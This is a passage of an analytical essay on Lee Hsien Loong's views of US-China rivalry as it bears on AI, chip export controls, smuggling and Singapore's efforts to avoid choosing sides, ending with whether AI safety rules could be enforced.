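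Rules of this kind could deal with subsidies, because both powers use them and both complain about them. They are much less suited to chips, because trade law already lets governments make exceptions for national security, and the United States has long held that no outside body may review its use of those exceptions. A useful rule for chips would have to define which ones count as military, and enforcing it would require inspections of data centres, which neither power has offered. Lee did not propose anything this specific.

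By October 2023, Western governments had begun to speak of "de-risking", meaning cutting only the dangerous dependencies. Lee (2023), in *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Asia Future Summit 2023*, called this understandable but "risky and costly", and said it might still end in bifurcation. He was more hopeful about Asia, which he still thought unlikely to split into two camps.

### Where AI falls among the global problems

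At the same summit Lee sorted climate change problems into "three buckets". One held matters such as carbon markets and electricity grids, where countries naturally gain by working together. A harder one was cutting emissions, which he compared to a game of chicken because each country would rather the others moved first. The hardest was who owes whom for the carbon already in the air. His prepared remarks named climate change, pandemic preparedness and "shared peace and prosperity" as problems that countries at odds with one another cannot solve. He did not include AI in either list, and mentioned it only in a joke about learning the piano.

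Others can try to place AI in Lee's scheme, though he may not agree with the result. Shared methods for testing whether a model is safe resemble the electricity grids, since every country can use them. Holding back on dangerous capabilities resembles cutting emissions, but a country that does it alone may lose a military advantage rather than just some money.

Four weeks later, after joining the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain by video, he spoke about AI directly. He said countries needed to work together to understand, develop and deploy frontier AI and to shape its safeguards, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board (2023). He said nothing there about who should have the chips. On another occasion as prime minister, he wondered whether ten times more chips or computing would bring AI to the point of real conversation, or whether it would hit a limit and need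 a new idea (Asia News Network's *While unknowns in AI remain, S’pore must gain experience, understand pitfalls*). He did not connect this with export controls, but they would hold China back a good deal if progress comes from more chips, and much less if it comes from new ideas.

Lee added little on technology during his US visit in November 2024. At Harvard, he said every power promises not to make others choose sides, "but everybody wants you to be on their side" (Lee (2024), *SM Lee Hsien Loong at the 2024 Edwin L. Godkin Lecture*). The discussion afterwards did not touch on chips or AI, and he told a student only that the future would be connected "in one way or the other, despite bifurcation" (Prime Minister's Office Singapore (2024), *Conversation with SM Lee Hsien Loong*). The next day in New York, he told guests of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, that security and staying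 ahead of rivals were beginning to outrank economics, and he mentioned AI as a wave that investors hoped to catch (Lee (2024), *SM Lee Hsien Loong at GIC Insights 2024*).

### Can the United States hold China back?

Lee had put his view of China's prospects most bluntly a month earlier, in Prime Minister's Office Singapore's *SM Lee Hsien Loong at the FutureChina Global Forum 2024* (2024). He said some Westerners believe their measures will keep China down, and "I tell them they are wrong". As evidence, he cited electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels, of which China made about 80% of the world's supply. He warned his Chinese hosts just as firmly against underestimating the Americans.

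These examples show what Chinese industry can do, but they are weak evidence about chips, because nobody had cut China off from the tools for making solar panels. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and ASML has never been allowed to ship one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a working prototype of the machine and its light source, but had not yet made a usable chip and might not until 2028 or 2030.

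Chip controls could slow China's AI without stopping it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a developer with a quarter of its rival's computing power needs two halvings, or about sixteen months, to match what the rival can do today. In general, the delay is eight months multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the rival's computing power to the weaker developer's. This is a rough model, and it assumes that the weaker developer learns of the new methods. On these assumptions, a developer short of chips can still reach every level of ability, but later, and it stays behind for as long as the shortage lasts.

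Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places of its index. The best model that anyone could download was Chinese, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger.

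A gap of some months suggests that the controls have not stopped China. It does not prove that they have slowed China either, because American companies also have more money and had a head start. Copying also narrows the gap. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on its model's answers.

Better evidence of slowing comes from the Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek conceded that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American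 ones within three to five years at 20% or less. He said serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. A developer gains little by admitting a weakness in its own product, although companies sometimes exaggerate a shortage to win government help.

The controls have also never been tight enough for a clean test. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia made versions of its chips for China that calculated as fast as before but communicated with other chips slowly enough to fall below the rules' limit on communication speed. DeepSeek trained the model behind its January 2025 breakthrough on 2,048 H800s, one of these versions. Washington closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the communication test, and in December 2024 it restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip made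 for China, in April 2025, but said in July that it would allow sales again. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

Smuggling has weakened the controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News. Smuggling, often cited as proof that the controls do not work, also shows that Chinese buyers will pay extra and risk prosecution for American chips, which they would be unlikely to do if Chinese ones were as good.

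Lee's claim is therefore right if it means that the United States cannot stop China from building advanced AI. It is weaker as an argument against controls, because Washington could be satisfied with a delay. A seven-month delay matters a great deal if AI is improving quickly and the leader can use its models to build better ones, but less if the advantage goes to whoever uses AI most widely. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US*, argues that wide use may matter more for Asia than who has the smartest new model.

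China has meanwhile begun to build its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps, and exempts technology that is already public. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the list is final, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. Beijing evidently thinks it has AI worth withholding, which few people would have said in October 2022. The draft fits Lee's account of precautions that lead to counter-precautions,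 although a government with valuable technology might have wanted such controls whatever Washington did.

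## AI and the pressure to choose sides, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 Lee began to describe AI as an area of competition between the two powers. According to *SM Lee Hsien Loong at the Chatham House Dialogue (Oct 2025)* (2025), the official transcript of his appearance at the London foreign-policy institute, he said Americans saw China as a "pacing challenge", a rival catching up in technology, size and military power, and were determined to stay ahead in all of these "and also in things like AI". China's reply, as he put it, was that "my right to develop is a red line". He did not expect this contradiction to go away. China might now grow at 3 to 5% a year instead of 8 to 10%, he said, but it had 1.4 billion people and would still matter.

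At the Shangri-La Dialogue in 2019, Lee blamed a lack of strategic trust, which better communication could in principle repair. By 2025 he was describing a conflict of aims, in which one country intends to stay first and the other insists on its right to overtake. Better communication would not necessarily resolve that conflict. AI was only one item on his list, and he did not say whether a lead in AI matters more than a lead in anything else.

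Three days later Trump and Xi agreed to a truce on tariffs and rare earths. In January 2026, in *SM Lee Hsien Loong at the Regional Outlook Forum 2026 Dialogue* (2026), Lee said that fear of the economic cost might keep the peace for as long as three years, but that the two governments had not addressed the underlying issues "at all". He said the United States wanted to keep the Chinese "if not down, at least some distance below them". He also described the American worry more sympathetically than before. China says it accepts the present order, he said, but Americans ask whether it will still say so when its economy is 20 or 30% larger than theirs.

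China's leaders may be sincere today, but they cannot bind themselves or their successors to behave the same way once China is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Speeches and summits cannot solve it, which is probably why Lee expected the tension to outlast the truce.

### Poison pill clauses

At the same forum, a researcher asked whether small states now had to choose a side. Lee answered, as he had at Harvard, that every power denies asking them to choose but wants them to. As evidence of this pressure, he cited poison pill clauses, which let one party cancel a trade deal if the other makes an agreement with a third country the first disapproves of. He said recent American deals with Malaysia, Vietnam and Indonesia included such clauses, as did the US-Mexico-Canada agreement from the first Trump administration.

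Under the North American agreement, if one member signs a free trade deal with a "non-market" country, the other two can end the pact with six months' notice and continue without that member. Malaysia's October 2025 agreement with the United States uses a looser test. If Malaysia makes a new trade deal that endangers essential American interests, and talks fail, Washington can cancel the agreement and bring back higher tariffs. Malaysia also promised to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that endangers those interests. Washington decides which interests are essential, so a Malaysian official considering a data agreement with China has to guess whether it would be acceptable, and that uncertainty can deter a deal even if Washington never invokes the clause.

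Singapore's 2004 trade agreement with the United States has no clause like Malaysia's. In November 2026, Singapore and China opened talks to upgrade their free trade agreement, possibly to cover the digital economy (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). Under Malaysia's terms, Singapore would have had to consider Washington's reaction first. It is formally freer than Malaysia, though Washington could still show its displeasure through chip licences.

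Lee advised resisting the pressure to choose sides and keeping links with all parties, so that one can say "I have some options". A buyer with a second supplier can refuse the first one's conditions. Lee's advice seems right for investment. In 2025 China became the largest source of new fixed asset investment in Singapore, ahead of the United States for the first time, according to Malay Mail (2026), although American companies still have far more invested there in total.

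The argument is much weaker for the best AI chips, because there is no second supplier of equal quality. The US Commerce Department also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls. A Singapore data centre that turned to Huawei to escape American conditions might run into another American rule. Lee made a point about finance that also fits chips, though he did not extend it to them. He told the Chatham House audience that anyone who holds dollar assets is exposed to "considerable extra territorial influence" from Washington, and that people hold them anyway for lack of an alternative.

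Asked how Singapore handles pressure from big powers, Lee recalled Michael Fay, an American teenager whom a Singapore court sentenced to six strokes of the cane for vandalism in 1994. After President Clinton asked for clemency, Singapore cut the sentence to four strokes, and it stayed on good terms with the United States. Lee said this approach had worked so far, but that "at some point the pressure may become overwhelming".

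Singapore's position on chip enforcement in 2026 looks like the same kind of compromise. Singapore will not enforce American export controls, but Wong said it was ready to help US officials check how advanced chips are used, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). Such a compromise depends on Singapore being able to meet part of a demand, which would be harder if Washington asked it to turn away Chinese AI companies altogether.

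### Shanghai and the Boyer Lecture

Lee spoke about AI at more length in Shanghai on 22 May 2026, at the end of a five-day visit to China. By then he treated AI mostly as something Singapore had to learn to use. He said the Chinese were "using AI in a very extensive way" while planning for its effects on jobs, and that Singapore should learn from both the use and the planning, according to The Star's *Singapore-China ties based on mutual benefit, with opportunities in AI, ageing* (2026). He added that the Chinese did not find it easy either, but "if they can do it, we can do it, too".

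In discussing this learning, Lee was careful to say that Singapore was a separate, sovereign country that was friends with both powers and would take positions based on its own interests. He did not expect to end up with "an exclusive bloc and only one direction to go", because he thought neither outside powers nor the Chinese would accept a region divided into closed spheres.

The interview came a week after Trump and Xi met in Beijing. Lee thought the summit had gone well, but repeated that the issues between the two countries were old and complex. *Strengthened China-US AI ties stressed* (The Star, 2026) reported that the two powers had agreed that month to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but in The Star's account of the interview, Lee did not call for them to cooperate on it. He still made his clearest call for countries to work together on AI safeguards in 2023, after the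 Bletchley summit.

If Lee is right that the benefit comes from using AI widely, a small country can gain a lot without building the best model, provided it can still get models from both the US and China. Singapore has acted on this. In November 2025, its national AI programme released a version of its South-east Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier versions built on American models.

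On 8 November 2026 Lee gave one of the Boyer Lectures, an annual series on Australia's national broadcaster. In the abridged text, *Australia and Asia must make common cause in an uncertain world* (2026), he credited Australia's ties to both America and Asia with helping to prevent "rival closed blocs from forming on opposite shores of the Pacific". Australia is an American ally, but its largest trading partner is China, followed by South-east Asia and then the United States. Wong Pei Ting (2026) reported in *Australia should deepen ties with Asia to give itself more room* that Lee wanted the region's countries to work together on development and not to judge one another only by where they stood between Washington and Beijing.

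Lee again argues for keeping options open, this time with middle powers as partners. These partnerships would help Singapore with trade, energy and defence, but less with advanced computing, because Australia buys from the same American companies as Singapore.

### Pax Silica, the draft letter and WAICO

Puel (2026), in *Le dilemme de Singapour*, asks whether it is still possible to avoid choosing between China and the United States. On AI, both have been building organisations that make avoiding that choice more awkward.

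The State Department launched Pax Silica, a US-led coalition of states on AI and its supply chains, in December 2025. Members sign a non-binding declaration that covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Singapore signed at the launch, along with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and Britain, and India joined in February 2026. Members undertake to reduce excessive dependence on others and to protect sensitive technology. The declaration does not name China, but China is clearly the country they have in mind.

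Singapore can reasonably say that it did not choose a side by signing, because no member promised to stop doing business with China. But it has leaned toward the United States by joining a coalition designed to make the AI supply chain rely less on China, Singapore's largest trading partner.

A draft US letter of August 2026 went further and told partners to pick sides. It counts against Lee's observation in January that the powers never openly ask countries to choose, although a draft is not settled policy and Singapore did not have to answer it. The effect on Singapore would depend on what picking a side meant in practice. It would lose little by staying out of a Chinese-led organisation, but a great deal by giving up Chinese models, customers and investment.

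Premier Li Qiang proposed the Chinese organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2025, to be based there. He warned that a few countries and companies might otherwise keep AI to themselves. China has presented WAICO largely as a way for developing countries to share in the technology and its rules.

WAICO only partly fits Lee's 2019 prediction that China would create its own institutions if it were shut out of existing ones. China signed the Bletchley declaration on AI safety in 2023 and takes part in the United Nations' work on AI, so it had not been shut out completely. However, the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States convened in 2024 included Singapore but not China.

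Singapore's position on WAICO is less clear than its membership of Pax Silica. The AI work it announced with China in November 2026 was bilateral. Its media and technology regulator and a Chinese government research academy finished "mapping" their AI governance frameworks, Yew reported. They matched the two frameworks' requirements, so a company that meets one framework can see what else it must do to meet the other. Singapore has done the same with the main American risk framework. The mappings save companies some work and don't require anyone to join anything, but neither government has to accept the other's tests.

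### Wong's concession

On 21 November 2026, after meeting Trump and Xi that week, Prime Minister Wong said some split might be inevitable in sensitive, high-end technology. He hoped countries would stay free to use American, Chinese and other technology everywhere else, Yew reported in CNA's *Some US-China bifurcation may be inevitable, but Singapore still has room* (2026). Wong said that how the two powers handled AI and chips was "between the two of them" and that Singapore wanted to do business with both, according to Low's *Singapore can ‘make a good living’ in a multipolar world* (2026).

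If the most advanced AI splits into American and Chinese systems, Singapore will have to choose between them, although Wong did not put it that way or name a side. Singapore already has little choice in chips, because it depends on American designs.

Wong's concession is consistent with Lee's position, because Lee was talking in May about a country's whole alignment and Wong about certain technologies. Two days before his concession, Wong had also urged the region to resist division into competing economic blocs, as CNA's *Asia-Pacific must resist becoming divided into competing economic blocs* (2026) reported. But Wong did concede part of a position that Lee had defended. Wong's hope depends on distrust staying within a few sensitive areas, whereas Lee had warned in 2019 that distrust of one system spreads to the rest.

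Wong's own example, self-driving cars, suggests this will be difficult. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide already run trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028. But the United States has barred Chinese software for connected cars, starting with 2027 models, because it considers the software a security risk. Both Chinese companies have also built their driving computers around Nvidia chips. Singapore can host companies from both countries partly because Washington has not asked it to exclude the Chinese ones.

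Small states also have reason to fear cooperation among the big powers. After a summit of the United States, China and Russia, Wong cautioned against a world run by the three of them, according to Yew. Singapore would then face no pressure to choose sides, but the three powers could make decisions without consulting it.

### Rules that include China

Lee's case for including China in international rules is about trade, and he did not apply it to AI. At Chatham House he said that if China and the United States both stayed outside the rules-based trading system, the other countries would be "playing chess without the king and the queen".

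The inference is fairly strong, however, because the best models that anyone can download are Chinese. If only the United States and its allies agreed on safety rules for developers, people in those countries could still download a Chinese model that the rules had never covered.

Wong's government has applied the argument directly to AI. Wong and Li discussed the need for international coordination on AI safety in November. In September, Singapore minister Tan Kiat How said countries with different regulatory approaches could still find common ground on testing and incident reporting (Lee Li Ying, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). In October, Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting serious AI incidents, so that lessons would be shared across countries and companies (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting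 pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

Wong proposed his pilot at a leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, whose leaders had a month earlier issued a call for control of the most advanced models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Wong asked for much less, which may make his pilot easier for both powers to accept.

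### Coalitions of small states

At Chatham House, Lee also returned to his 2019 proposal that small groups of countries should write rules first and let others join. "Minnows do tend to school together," he said. His newest example was the Future of Investment and Trade Partnership, which he said began with about 14 small countries, including Singapore, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. He hoped bigger countries would join in a way that balanced them against each other and left room for the small ones.

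Lee was again talking about trade, but Singapore's ministers have carried the idea over to AI. Josephine Teo gave a small state's view of AI governance in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office* (2026), and noted that the Forum of Small States, which Singapore convenes at the UN, has about 108 members. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a compact between governments, technology companies and the wider world, with a say for small states, according to CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026).

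The trade model only partly applies to AI. Two small countries that recognise each other's electronic documents save money at once, even if no one else joins, but an agreement between them to limit dangerous AI models restrains no one if neither has a company that builds such models. Small countries can still set conditions for selling AI in their markets, pool reports of accidents, and host people who would not otherwise meet. In April 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions, who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research. That is roughly as much influence as Lee claims for small states, which he said can "nudge things a bit this way or the other".

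Lee offered fewer ideas about the companies themselves. When someone at the January forum asked how governments could hold unelected technology magnates to account, he said the first step was to keep money out of politics, and cited Singapore's election spending limit of about $5 per voter. Keeping money out of politics may help a government regulate freely at home, but his answer did not address what countries should agree on.

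### Could anyone enforce such rules?

The main objection to rules that include China is that a rival may sign them and cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. AI seems at least as easy to hide. Anyone with access to a model's trained parameters can copy them, and a company can train a military model in the same building as a commercial one.

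Lee himself gave the objection some support. He recalled that China had held up Australian wine and oysters, and Philippine bananas, during political disputes. Each case had a technical explanation, but together they made people ask, "Are we absolutely sure that trade is trade and politics is politics?" He said China had often complied when it lost WTO cases in its early years as a member, but he was not sure it still did, and that restraint does not come naturally to any great power. AI rules would if anything be harder to enforce than trade rules, because an exporter notices at once when its wine is stuck at the border, while a government might never learn that a rival had broken a promise about AI training.

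How much this matters depends on the rule. If China read other countries' incident reports and filed none of its own, the honest countries would lose little and would still learn from one another. But a country that secretly broke a limit on how powerful a model may be could gain a military lead, so such a limit would need inspection. Inspectors could look for the many thousands of chips and the large amounts of electricity that the largest training runs use. Singapore has offered to help with American chip checks, but it needs American chips and has no rival programme to protect. China would be very unlikely to accept inspectors in its data centres unless the United States let Chinese inspectors into American ones.
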